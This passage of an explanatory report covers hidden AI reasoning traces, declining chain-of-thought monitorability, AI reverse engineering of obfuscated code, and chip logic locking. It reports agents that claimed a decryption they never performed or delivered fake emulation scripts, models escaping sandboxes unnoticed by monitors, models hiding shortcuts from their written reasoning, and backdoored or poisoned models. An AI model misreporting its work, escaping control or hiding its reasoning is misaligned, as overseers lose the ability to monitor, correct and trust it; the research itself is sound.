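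The teacher improved because the rewriting model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, was larger, with about 120 billion parameters, and corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. A company protecting its best model would usually have no stronger model to do the rewriting, so it should not expect the same gain.

A determined rival may also be able to weaken the effect on student models. Ma and colleagues tried two countermeasures, paraphrasing the traces and giving more weight to their most informative steps, and both made the students worse. But the paraphrasing tool dates from 2021, and a rival with a capable model could discard the traces and have its model write new reasoning that leads to the same answers. The experiments mostly covered training by direct imitation, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of distillation need further work.

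They also used rewriting to mark a copier's model. They inserted a secret trigger and a paired response into 10% of the traces, and students trained on those traces learned the pairing. The teacher's owner could then send the trigger to a suspect model and look for the response. With 20 queries, this test detected at least 99% of the copies of each of three student models, with a false-alarm rate of at most 2%. The mark is a defensive backdoor, but a customer who later bought the copied model would also get hidden behaviour that even the seller might not know about.

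### Whether a rewritten trace is still evidence

A trace can serve as an argument that the answer is right or as a record of how the model reached it. A rewritten trace may still contain a valid argument even if it no longer shows how the model reached the answer. For example, if it contains a valid calculation of 47 × 36, a reader can confirm the answer by checking each line, whoever wrote it, which is enough for many customers.

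An auditor often needs a model's original reasoning trace, not a rewritten version. Suppose a purchasing agent built on an AI model recommends a supplier because the supplier's web page contained hidden text telling AI systems to choose it. The original trace might mention that text. A rewritten trace could justify the same choice by price and delivery time, and every statement in it could be true. The auditor would then see sound reasons for the recommendation but have no sign that the hidden text caused it.

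On MATH, the rewriting changed more than the wording. When the rewriting model corrected a wrong answer, the customer saw a correct answer and a correct derivation, neither of which the teacher had produced. Such a trace is evidence about the teacher and rewriter combined, and would mislead anyone using it to judge the teacher alone. Summaries carry a similar risk, because whoever writes them decides what to omit.

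Ma and colleagues compare their method, which rewrites a finished trace, with two earlier defences that change the trace as the model writes it. Antidistillation Sampling alters how the model picks each token, and DOGe retrains the model's final layer. Both lowered the teacher model's accuracy and often produced unnatural text. They are also worse for monitoring, because they leave no clean version for the developer's safety staff to read, whereas rewriting preserves the original.

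### The recovery of hidden traces in August 2026

In August 2026 Panfilov and colleagues showed that they could recover encrypted reasoning traces from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Encryption had seemed safer than rewriting, since a rival can't learn from text it can't read. They tested 120 competitive programming problems per model. Judging by the number of tokens billed, the median recovered trace was as long as the original, and between 82% and 89% of traces came within 5% of the original length. The matching lengths make it unlikely that much was missing, though they don't prove that every word was right.

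The researchers told the companies about the flaw before publishing, and all three have since fixed it, so the published attacks no longer work. The cryptographer Matthew Green had reported the underlying weakness in May, but at first the companies did not accept that it affected security.

As a commercial defence, this secrecy mainly delays rivals. A single flaw exposed the reasoning of several generations of models from all three companies, and no fix can take back traces that a rival has already recovered. The delay may still be worthwhile if a better model will soon be on sale. Panfilov and colleagues also point out that the reasoning is only "semi-hidden", because a model must be able to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it.

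Rivals may have learned from these models anyway. The researchers started a response from Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with the opening of a recovered Claude trace. The rest of Kimi K3's reasoning and its answer shifted towards Claude's style. Other models they tried, such as Inkling, did not react this way. The result suggests that Kimi K3 was trained on Claude's output, but it doesn't show whether that output included hidden traces or only Claude's visible text, which is plentiful online.

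The secrecy put some customers' private information at risk. Programmers often publish logs of their work with AI agents, and many of those logs contained encrypted blocks. From 315,320 blocks in public logs, the researchers recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, including 62 keys to online services and 33 passwords. The people who published the logs could not see these secrets, so they could not have removed them selectively. Panfilov and colleagues advise users to strip the blocks from a log before sharing it, and to treat any secrets in blocks they have already shared as compromised.

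### Who can still read the reasoning

The developer can read the full trace as the model writes it, and holds the key to the encrypted version. Customers and most outside researchers see only the answer and perhaps the summary. Panfilov and colleagues observe that safety research on commercial models is largely done without the full traces. For a short time, the recovered traces let outsiders check theories about how these models reason, which they could previously test only against summaries.

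A few outside evaluators get more access, but only with the developer's permission. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, evidently saw some of the reasoning of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, because it reported a passage in which the model wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought (another name for the trace).

Hidden reasoning also makes the software these models write harder to audit. A company that uses one of them to write a program has the program and an encrypted record of the model's reasoning. If an auditor later asks why the program contains an odd branch, the company can supply its own instructions, earlier drafts and a summary of the reasoning, but it cannot supply the reasoning itself unless the model's developer agrees to help. An honest software supplier may therefore be unable to produce the evidence that would clear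 it.

### Reasoning that the model no longer writes down

Even the developer can read only what the model writes, and newer models don't need to write as much. This worries safety researchers because it is now typical for one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and the text it uses to plan them (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many properties that make such monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

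One of AISI's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested reached about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of difficulty. Astra's result means that a monitor could miss a plan of that difficulty if Astra never wrote it down, though it doesn't show that Astra usually hides its working.

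AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their traces. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to do so consistently over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use, without explicit instructions.

A third test shows what a monitor can catch without reading a model's reasoning. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required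 the most complicated actions. A customer who can't read their agent's trace is in much the same position as this monitor.

Making models better can reduce this visibility even if nobody intends it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that initial training that makes models better at predicting text also makes them better at reasoning without writing. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over what its trace contains. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more capable. Competition may speed this up, since companies are racing to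 build better models and a model that writes less is cheaper to run.

Researchers had expected this problem. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. Pachocki was also a senior researcher on OpenAI's November study. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reports that models may be getting safer even as they become harder to monitor, but outsiders will find that harder to confirm as traces become less informative.

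AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or needs long reasoning. It saw no sign that the trend would reverse on its own.

Training can also lead a model to leave reasoning out of its trace. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. A shortcut means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

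The 61% figure counts words, so it does not mean that the model took 61% fewer shortcuts openly. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, there were 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start. Silent ones would then have risen from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

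Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The example also supports OpenAI's non-commercial argument for hiding traces. A company whose customers read every trace would be under pressure to train away anything embarrassing, and could end up with a model that misbehaves as often but mentions it less. This is a much stronger reason to keep raw traces from customers than from an outside auditor bound to confidentiality, as long as the developer doesn't train the model to avoid whatever the auditor complains about.

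## How obfuscated code holds up against AI reverse engineers

An auditor who can't get the reasoning behind an AI-written program has to work from the program itself. Reverse engineers, who do this for a living, now hand much of the work to AI agents, which are models that operate analysis tools on their own. The best agents of 2026 understand small compiled programs about as well as skilled people do, but several layers of obfuscation can still stop an agent on a budget of a few dollars.

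### What each technique destroys and what it only moves

The function below prices an order at $12 a unit and takes off $50 if the customer orders more than 100 units.

```python
def order_price(units):
    price = units * 12
    if units > 100:
        price = price - 50
    return price
```

Renaming `order_price`, `units` and `price` to `f`, `a` and `b` destroys information. A reader may guess that the result is a price but can't derive it from the remaining code. Compilation, which translates source code into machine instructions, also discards comments and usually most names.

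Encoding a constant replaces a number with a calculation that produces it. The 100 could become `90 ^ 62`, where `^` compares the two numbers in binary and gives a 1 wherever their digits differ and a 0 wherever they match. Anyone who runs that calculation still gets 100.

An obfuscator can also rewrite arithmetic into a tangled equivalent. It might replace `price - 50` with

`(price ^ 50) - 2 * (~price & 50)`

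Here `~` flips every binary digit and `&` keeps the 1s that two numbers share. For 101 units, the price starts at 1212. The first bracket gives 1166 and the second gives 2, so the result is 1166 − 4 = 1162, which is also 1212 − 50. The two formulas agree for every whole number. Obfuscation removes only the record of which one the programmer wrote, and a reader who suspects a plain subtraction can prove that the two are equivalent.

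In code with control-flow flattening, such as the function `q` earlier, a number selects which step runs next, so the order of the steps depends on that number's successive values rather than on the layout of the code.

Virtualisation translates the function into an invented instruction set and supplies an interpreter to run it:

```python
def v(a):
    code, i, b = [7, 12, 3, 100, 9, 50], 0, a
    while i < len(code):
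        op, n = code[i], code[i + 1]
        i += 2
        if op == 7: b *= n
        if op == 3 and a <= n: i += 2
        if op == 9: b -= n
    return b
```

Instruction 7 multiplies, 9 subtracts, and 3 skips the next instruction unless the order is larger than the given number. The list now encodes the pricing rule, but the loop defines what each instruction does, so a reader has to work out the loop first. This loop is an interpreter, and an obfuscator can virtualise it as well, so that one invented machine runs inside another.

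Obfuscation can remove names, comments and the choice between equivalent forms, but it must keep everything else because the computer needs it to run the program. These techniques therefore make code harder to read but can't guarantee that a reader will fail to understand it. (Provable obfuscation, covered in a later section, aims for such a guarantee.) For an auditor, renaming removes evidence of what the maker intended, while the other four techniques mostly hide how the program works.

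### One small program in 22 versions

Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* gives the most detailed prices for removing these layers. It describes an April 2026 test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a program that checks an eight-character password. The program scrambles the user's input in four rounds, using keys derived from one stored number, and compares the result with eight stored bytes. The password is not stored in the file, so the model had to work out the scrambling and reverse it.

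The researchers made 21 protected versions with Tigress, an academic obfuscator, and kept one unprotected version as a control. Opus 4.6 could examine each compiled file with the analysis program IDA Pro and write its own scripts, but its task was to solve the puzzle without running the file. A second copy of Opus 4.6 graded the work and stopped runs it judged to be stuck.

In the table, A and B are two virtual machine designs. "Run-time generation" means the file holds the program in encoded form and produces the machine instructions only as it runs. A plus sign after a cost marks a run that the supervising model stopped. The last column shows a second round, in which the researchers took most of the solved versions and set Tigress's options to their most aggressive.

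| Protection | Result | Cost | Cost at strongest settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Solved | $0.43 | $0.36 |
| Tangled arithmetic | Solved | $0.47 | $0.71 |
| Encoded constants | Solved | $1.65 | |
| Flattening | Solved | $1.27 | $1.69 |
| Virtualisation A | Solved | $6.00 | $5.07 |
| Virtualisation B | Run hung | | |
| Run-time generation | Failed | $5.90 | |
| Run-time generation, encrypted | Failed | $6+ | |
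| Constants + arithmetic | Solved | $1.08 | $1.21 |
| Flattening + arithmetic | Solved | $1.47 | $6.60 |
| Virtualisation A + arithmetic | Solved | $3.85 | $5.96 |
| Virtualisation A + constants | Failed | $5+ | |
| Virtualisation B + arithmetic | Run hung | | |
| Flattening + virtualisation B | Failed | $3+ | |
| Encrypted generation + arithmetic | Failed | $3+ | |
| Virtualisation A + constants + arithmetic | Failed | $6+ | |
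| Virtualisation B + constants + arithmetic | Partly solved | $3.30 | |
| Encrypted generation + constants + arithmetic | Failed | $2+ | |
| Flattening + virtualisation A + arithmetic | Failed | $5+ | |
| Flattening + constants + arithmetic | Failed | $3+ | |
| Double virtualisation | Failed | $6+ | |
| Double virtualisation + constants + arithmetic | Failed | $5+ | |

Opus 4.6 solved 8 of the 20 versions that gave a usable result, including the control. It solved none of the last seven, six of which combine at least three layers while the other nests two virtual machines. By these figures a solved version cost $2.03 on average and an unsolved one at least $4.43. (The article's text gives $2.39 and $4.83, which don't match its own table.)

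Failure here means the model had not found the password after spending roughly $2 to $6. In the doubly virtualised version, it worked out the outer machine's instruction set, but that used up most of its budget. Elastic Security Labs thinks it might have finished with unlimited money and a little guidance.

At the strongest settings, the model still solved every version it had solved before. Flattening with tangled arithmetic became 4.5 times as expensive to read, apparently because flattening produced enormous functions, whereas the parts of Tigress's virtual machines stayed small. The smaller differences may be noise, since the table has only one run per version in each round. For instance, virtualisation alone cost more to solve than virtualisation with tangled arithmetic added. The researchers also found that a supplier can cheaply tune obfuscation against AI readers.

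### Later models often run the code instead of reading it

Anthropic has since released several stronger models, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of this test with them. The closest later evidence is Quarkslab's *Defeating AI assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to*, from August 2026. Quarkslab, a security company that develops software protections, asked agents to recover hidden text from protected programs. Most sessions used Opus 4.6, and the later ones used Opus 5. Unlike the agents in the Elastic test, these agents could run code as well as read it.

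The agents often succeeded, taking about 45 minutes on average at one stage of the work. They found the routine that decoded the text, copied it out and ran it, but Quarkslab never saw an agent undo a protection, even with Opus 5. In the pricing example, this is like calling `v(101)` to learn the price of 101 units without finding out what instruction 7 does. Recon's *Deobfuscation in the Age of Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, similarly describes the main advance as models coordinating existing tools, rather than suddenly understanding obfuscated code perfectly.

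A thief who wants a password can get it just by running the code, but an auditor who wants to rule out hidden behaviour learns much less that way, because ordinary inputs won't trigger a backdoor. The Elastic test discouraged running the code, so it came closer to measuring what an auditor needs.

The agents' reports were also unreliable. One agent found a file of answers that the researchers had left in its workspace, then described in detail a decryption it never performed. Several others delivered scripts that claimed to emulate the program but just printed the right text. An auditor could catch such scripts by changing the hidden text and running them again. False alarms may be harder to catch. Agents repeatedly mistook Quarkslab's own protective checks for signs of spyware, and they sounded equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

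Two weaker sources conflict. Bear (2026), in *The Mythos Era*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 used 970 times as many tokens on a protected application as on the unprotected one and found no vulnerability. Bear is a product manager at Thales, which sells software protection. A forum post, *Deobfuscating two JS obfuscators (VM bytecode + control-flow flattening) with Claude Code*, describes an agent that removed nine layers of obfuscation from a JavaScript program in about ten minutes. That program was a public demonstration and began as only 13 lines. If both accounts are accurate, difficulty depends less on the number of layers than on what the layers are and how much code they protect.

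### How well agents read compiled code

Agents no longer need source code to understand a small program. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with 48 human analysts on two compiled programs that were difficult because of their protocols and cryptography. People and models had the same kind of tools and could not run the programs. Each analysis was scored out of seven for how much of the program it explained.

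The ten best-performing people averaged 6.7 on the first program and 5.5 on the second. GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 6.8 and 6.0, and Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 did about as well. These three models took around 11 minutes per program, while the people took 75 minutes on the first and 47 on the second. The other six models were less consistent, and some small ones scored zero on the first program.

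When Doria and colleagues repeated the test with the original source code instead of the analysis tool's reconstruction, the three best models' scores hardly changed. Ordinary compilation, which helped hide Volkswagen's defeat device for years, is now weak protection for a small program. The source of both programs was public before some of the models finished training, which may have helped them.

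Large programs remain harder for AI models. People returned to the same functions repeatedly, while the strong models fetched most of the code, kept it in context, and rarely went back to a function they had already seen. In a sample of 4,000 real programs, 39% of the Windows applications were too big for the models' approach even with a million-token context window, the highest share of any group. Obfuscation that makes programs larger will push more of them over the limit.

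Agents are less reliable when programs have protections. In *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues (2026) tried three agents on 24 puzzles from 2025 hacking contests. Most of the puzzles used some protection. The agents could run the programs and had up to three attempts at each puzzle. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro solved 19. Of the two command-line agents, Anthropic's Claude Code solved 15 and OpenAI's Codex CLI solved 14.

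Removing the decompiler, which turns machine instructions back into something like source code, made little difference. Claude Code solved two more puzzles without it. How hard a puzzle was for people did not reliably predict how hard it was for agents. All three agents solved one puzzle that only 2.1% of contestants had solved, while Codex failed on another that 36% had solved. In the failed runs, Nishizaka and colleagues often saw an agent accept a wrong early conclusion or stick to a plan that wasn't working.

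### Whether more money would help

The evidence conflicts on whether a larger budget would turn these failures into successes. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran nine models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 88 contest puzzles and recorded how far each attempt got through eight stages of reverse engineering. Solve rates ranged from 45% for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, to 62% for Claude Opus 4.7. A solved puzzle cost between $0.86 and $2.87.

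On the harder of the two puzzle sets, agents traced how control passed through the program equally often in successful and failed attempts. But they went on to recognise the central algorithm in 76% of successful attempts and only 46% of failed ones, and to work out what a valid input must satisfy in 49% and 19%, respectively. Raising the budget from $3 to $5 per puzzle turned only 14% of Opus 4.7's failures into successes. Other changes, such as telling a model not to give up, did so for between 10% and 15% of failures.

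Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked competence rather than resources. This counts against Elastic Security Labs' guess that Opus 4.6 could have finished with more money, but not decisively, because a determined rival might spend far more than an extra $2. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro needed more than four hours to solve one heavily protected puzzle that the other two agents in the contest study failed to solve. None of these studies measured how often an agent succeeds with a budget of hundreds or thousands of dollars.

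Memorization inflates some of the solve rates. Opus 4.7 gave the exact answer to 7.4% of the easy puzzles when it saw only their descriptions and not the programs. It solved none of the harder puzzles this way, but just renaming those puzzles lowered GPT-5's success rate by 30 points on the ones it had solved before.

### Clean code that no longer means the same

An auditor may want a readable version of the whole program rather than a single secret. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested whether models can produce one. It applied all 63 combinations of six obfuscation techniques to about 2,000 small programs, then asked models to clean up the decompiled code. Since that code can't run, the paper used a statistical score to estimate how close its meaning was to that of the unobfuscated version.

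ChatDEOB, a small model trained specifically for this task, scored 78% on programs with one layer of obfuscation and 58% on those with six. DeepSeek-R1, a general model that reasons at length before answering, still scored 63% with six layers. Scores fell gradually as layers were added, whereas the failure in the Elastic test was abrupt because finding a password requires getting every step right.

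The models did worse than these scores suggest. Code with fake branches scored 71% before any model processed it and 69% after DeepSeek-R1 cleaned it. DeepSeek-R1 lowered the score for four of the six techniques, but it made the code look much simpler. For tangled arithmetic, a standard estimate of reading effort fell from about 498,000 to 103,000, compared with 77,500 for the original programs. Simpler code that no longer does what the original did could mislead an auditor more than the obfuscated code would. An older rule-based tool, D810, scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1 on flattened code, but such tools could not process combinations of techniques. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

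Experiments with small models in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) help explain why obfuscation confuses them. Across four models, obfuscation lowered accuracy on true-or-false questions about programs by between 6 and 12 points. In one example, a model recognised the function name `binomialCoefficient` and applied the textbook formula. After the researchers renamed the function and added useless code, the model worked through the program line by line and still got the right answer.

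Rong and colleagues recovered much of this loss without retraining the model. They used conventional program analysis to find the statements that the output depends on, then directed the model's attention to them.

Misleading names reduce models' accuracy more than missing ones. Le and colleagues gave seven small models the same tasks they had given students. The best model answered 64% correctly both on plain code and after ordinary renaming. With misleading names it scored 52%, lower than its 56% on code that was both renamed and flattened. No model matched the most experienced students, who had seemed to do better when the names were misleading.

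Training can narrow the gap. *OASIF* (2026) describes a method for teaching models to follow obfuscated machine code, tested on instruction sets that were not in the training data. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 33% to 50% on code protected by VMProtect, a commercial virtualiser, but only from 9% to 15% on code from another product, Themida.

Published results probably overstate how well AI handles obfuscated code. Radey, West and Fawaz (2026) reviewed reverse engineering agents in *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* and found that many studies exclude obfuscated programs because they are too difficult. They also cite an experiment in which control-flow flattening or fake branches cut the success of AI decompilation by more than 70%.

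### What a layer costs to add and to remove

A supplier's engineer has to switch on and test a layer of obfuscation only once, but the program then needs a little more computing each time it runs, because obfuscated code is larger and slower. In the JavaScript demonstration, obfuscation expanded 13 lines of code to 1,587. Few companies could accept that much growth across a whole product, so most would obfuscate only the most important parts.

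The reader pays separately for each program. The next table applies the Elastic prices to one program and to a million, assuming that every program behaves as the password checker did.

| Protection | Reading one | Reading a million | Programs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.43 | $0.43 million | All |
| Flattening + arithmetic | $1.47 | $1.47 million | All |
| The same, strongest settings | $6.60 | $6.6 million | All |
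| The seven heaviest combinations, on average | $4.33+ | $4.3 million+ | None |

For one important program, a layer that AI can remove costs more than it is worth. Compared with no protection, the layers in the third row add about $6 to the reader's costs, which is less than the supplier would spend on an engineer's time to add and test them. The heaviest combinations are worth more because they can make an attempt fail. But a rival that would gain $10 million from a copy could sensibly spend $100,000 on repeated attempts and human experts if that gave it more than a 1% chance of success.

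For a million programs, the advantage shifts to the supplier. Suppose an AI company's coding product writes a million small programs and automatically protects each one for one cent. The company spends $10,000, and reading them all costs an extra $6 million. With the heaviest combinations, a reader could spend over $4 million and solve none. Bulk reading is so expensive because of failed attempts, which accounted for 77% of spending in the 20 usable Elastic runs.

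A reader can reduce the cost of reading obfuscated programs by building a reusable tool that removes one obfuscator's layers. If the tool cost $50,000 to build and ten cents per program to run, reading a million programs would cost $150,000. The tool would not be worth building for a single cheap program, and it would work less well if the obfuscator varied its output from one program to the next.

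An auditor may not need to read every program. If a supplier had put hidden behaviour in 1% of its programs, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with 95% probability, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. At $6.60 per program, the sample would cost $1,980. This works only if the auditor can recognise the hidden behaviour when reading the program, and the sample would probably miss a single tampered program in the million.

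Unlike rivals, auditors with legal authority can also demand the readable source, or a machine-checked proof of what the program does, and reject the product if the supplier refuses. With the source, they can run the supplier's obfuscator with the same settings and check that the output is identical to the program on sale, which is much easier than reading the obfuscated version.

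## Locked and opaque chip designs

A software company can keep its readable source code to itself, but most chip designers have to send their complete physical layout to an outside manufacturer because advanced chip factories are so expensive. According to Liu, Zuzak and colleagues (2021) in *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact*, the biggest worry is overbuilding, in which the factory makes more chips than the designer ordered and sells the extras. A capable buyer can also copy the design by taking a finished chip apart and extracting its netlist, which lists every logic gate and the wires between them.

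A netlist is enough to clone a chip, but it is hard to understand. Engineers write their designs in register-transfer level (RTL) code, where adding one to a counter takes a single line. Design software then turns each line into many gates, a step much like compiling a program.

### Locking a circuit with a key

Logic locking adds gates that make a circuit work correctly only when it receives a secret key. The factory never gets the key. The designer loads it into tamper-proof memory on the chips it ordered, so any extra chips the factory makes don't work properly. Liu and colleagues reported in 2021 that a locked processor was already commercially available.

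A simple circuit might start a machine only when input a (the stop switch) is 0 and input b (the start button) is 1. It needs a NOT gate to reverse a and an AND gate to combine the result with b. To lock the circuit, the designer replaces the NOT gate with an XOR gate, which reverses a only if the first key bit is 1, and adds an XNOR gate after the AND gate, which reverses the output only if the second key bit is 0. With key 11, the locked circuit behaves exactly like the original. The table, which matches an example in Liu and colleagues, marks wrong outputs with a cross.

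| Input (a, b) | Correct output | Key 00 | Key 01 | Key 10 | Key 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 ✗ | 0 | 1 ✗ | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 0 ✗ | 0 ✗ | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 ✗ | 0 | 1 ✗ | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 ✗ | 1 ✗ | 0 |

### How a solver finds the key

Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, attacked such locks with a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that either finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist. The attacker needs the locked netlist and one working chip, which anyone can usually buy. The attack could go as follows on the small circuit above.

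1. The attacker gives the solver two copies of the locked netlist that share an input but may have different keys, and asks for a case where their outputs differ. The solver returns input 00 with keys 00 and 11.
2. The attacker feeds 00 to the working chip, which outputs 0. This rules out keys 00 and 10, which both give 1.
3. The attacker asks again, but now both keys must also agree with the recorded answer. Keys 01 and 11 do, and the solver finds that they differ on input 01. The chip outputs 1, so key 01 is wrong.
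4. The solver proves that no input can separate the keys that remain. Any key that fits all the recorded answers is therefore correct, and here only 11 does.

The attack is fast because one well-chosen input can eliminate many keys. *C-SAR* (2023) describes a case where a single input rules out all seven wrong keys.

### The price of resisting the solver

A designer can slow the solver down by making each input eliminate fewer keys, but then a wrong key does less damage. In the table, the three wrong keys give 8 wrong outputs in 12 cells. Reading down the columns, a wrong key fails on two-thirds of inputs on average. Reading across the rows, an input exposes two-thirds of the wrong keys on average. The two averages are always equal because they count the same cells. Liu and colleagues call this fraction γ and show that

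expected number of tests ≥ 1/γ

since a typical test removes at most a fraction γ of the wrong keys. For the small circuit the bound is 1.5, and the attack above took two tests.

Some locks make each wrong key fail on only one input in 2^64, which would keep a solver running for longer than anyone could wait. But a factory could then load any key into its extra chips and sell them, because buyers would almost never see an error. The bound guarantees that an attack is slow when γ is tiny, but it does not prove that a lock with a large γ can be broken quickly.

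In practice such locks did fall quickly. Liu and colleagues simulated a 32-bit processor whose multiplier they had locked with the best scheme of the time. The lock noticeably reduced the accuracy of the most error-tolerant machine-learning programs only at settings that the solver could defeat in about 1,000 rounds, which takes minutes. They proposed concentrating the errors on a few inputs that matter most to real programs. For a circuit with n input bits and m such inputs, the simplest version of their scheme should take (2^n + m)/2 rounds to defeat on average, or about 2 billion for n = 32.

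An attacker can still break a lock that defeats the solver by studying the circuit's structure. The simplest attack finds the locking gates and deletes them. SCONE, a lock published in 2025, had a less obvious flaw. It added m extra inputs to a circuit's original n, which appeared to raise the number of combinations from 2^n to 2^(n+m). In *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking*, Saha, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) pointed out that each extra input was a fixed XOR combination of the original ones. For example, if three inputs determine two more, the five wires have only 8 possible combinations, not 32. When the locked chip itself computed the extra inputs, the researchers recovered the XOR formulas exactly, in polynomial time, in every case they tried.

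Chhotaray, Labowski and Shrimpton (2026) report in *Bad Benchmarks and a Fourier-Analytic Framework* that efficient attacks have broken nearly all the practical design-hiding schemes of the past 15 years. They also found that most circuits in two standard test collections can't be hidden at all, because an attacker can use the circuits' inputs and outputs to learn roughly what they compute. Circuits in newer collections resisted this better.

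AI models can now do some of this analysis. For the student project *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hardware Vulnerability Discovery*, Geist gave models the SCONE paper and asked them to review its security. Google's Gemini 3.6 reconstructed the published attack almost completely, according to the AI model that graded the answers.

### Turning gates back into a readable design

An auditor who has only a netlist can now often recover a readable design from it. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) describes LOCA, a system that cuts a netlist into pieces, each containing all the logic that sets the next value of a group of related memory cells. AI agents rewrite the pieces as compact RTL, and a checker either proves each rewrite equivalent to the original gates or returns an example where it fails. More agents then combine the pieces, and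 the checker tests every new version.

A gate-by-gate copy would pass the proof, so Efe and colleagues counted a run as successful only if it also removed more than 60% of the basic logic operators. LOCA succeeded on 17 of 21 combinations of model and design, while models that received the whole netlist at once succeeded on 6. A typical run with Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 cost less than a dollar. The largest design that the final version recovered had 4,909 gates, far fewer than a modern processor has.

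The proof gives LOCA an advantage over AI tools that clean up obfuscated software, whose output often no longer does the same thing as the original. Efe and colleagues also tried five ways of disguising a netlist without changing what it does, such as using misleading names or rearranging gates. LOCA with Haiku still succeeded in 35 of 39 runs.

Locks held up better. LOCA could produce code equivalent to the locked circuit, but that code still had key inputs, so the original design stayed hidden without the key. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol guessed the right key in 69 of 120 replies. For one 16-bit key, which has 65,536 possible values, it was right 9 times out of 10 from the netlist alone. Efe and colleagues could check these guesses because they knew the keys, but an attacker without a working chip could not have. Repeating the question may not help either, since Haiku gave the same wrong key for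 one circuit all ten times.

An auditor with legal authority can avoid this problem by demanding the key. The auditor should do so before relying on any analysis of a locked design, because customers' chips will behave as the design does under the real key.

### Trojans and the missing reference

A hardware Trojan is a small malicious addition to a circuit, equivalent to a backdoor in software. Its trigger responds to a rare event by activating a payload, which does the damage, for instance by leaking an encryption key. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) describes one that resets a chip when the byte 10101010 is followed by 01010101. Two random bytes have a one in 65,536 chance of matching that pattern, so ordinary testing could find it. If the trigger were eight particular bytes in a row, the chance would be one in 2^64.

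Engineers have traditionally looked for Trojans by comparing a chip's power use, timing or temperature with those of a trusted "golden" chip, but such a chip is expensive and often impossible to get. If the only worry is that the factory added something, the designer's layout can serve as the reference. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) had one team make small changes to the layouts of four chips while another looked for them by comparing microscope images of the chips with the layout files. Their results were encouraging, but the method needs an advanced laboratory and assumes that the layout is clean, so it can't find a Trojan that the designer, or the designer's AI, put there.

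Equivalence checking uses the same construction as the solver attack. The auditor connects the delivered circuit and a reference design to the same inputs and uses a solver to search for an input that makes their outputs differ. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the circuits agree on every input, including those no tester would try. The check would expose even the eight-byte trigger, unless the reference also contained it.

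That condition is harder to meet when AI writes the reference. *RTLGuard* (2026) describes models poisoned during training to insert malicious logic when a request contains a certain trigger. A netlist made from such code would be equivalent to it, so it would pass an equivalence check even with the malicious logic.

The reference may also leave some behaviour undefined. *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (Dai and Yavuz, 2021) gives the example of an audio circuit that uses a three-bit register to record which of six steps it has reached. The register can hold eight values, so two never occur in normal use. An attacker might force the chip into one of them by physically disturbing it, and a specification that covers only the six steps would not define what the chip should do next. Comparing digital outputs also does not cover a payload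 that leaks a key through small changes in power use.

### Finding Trojans without a reference

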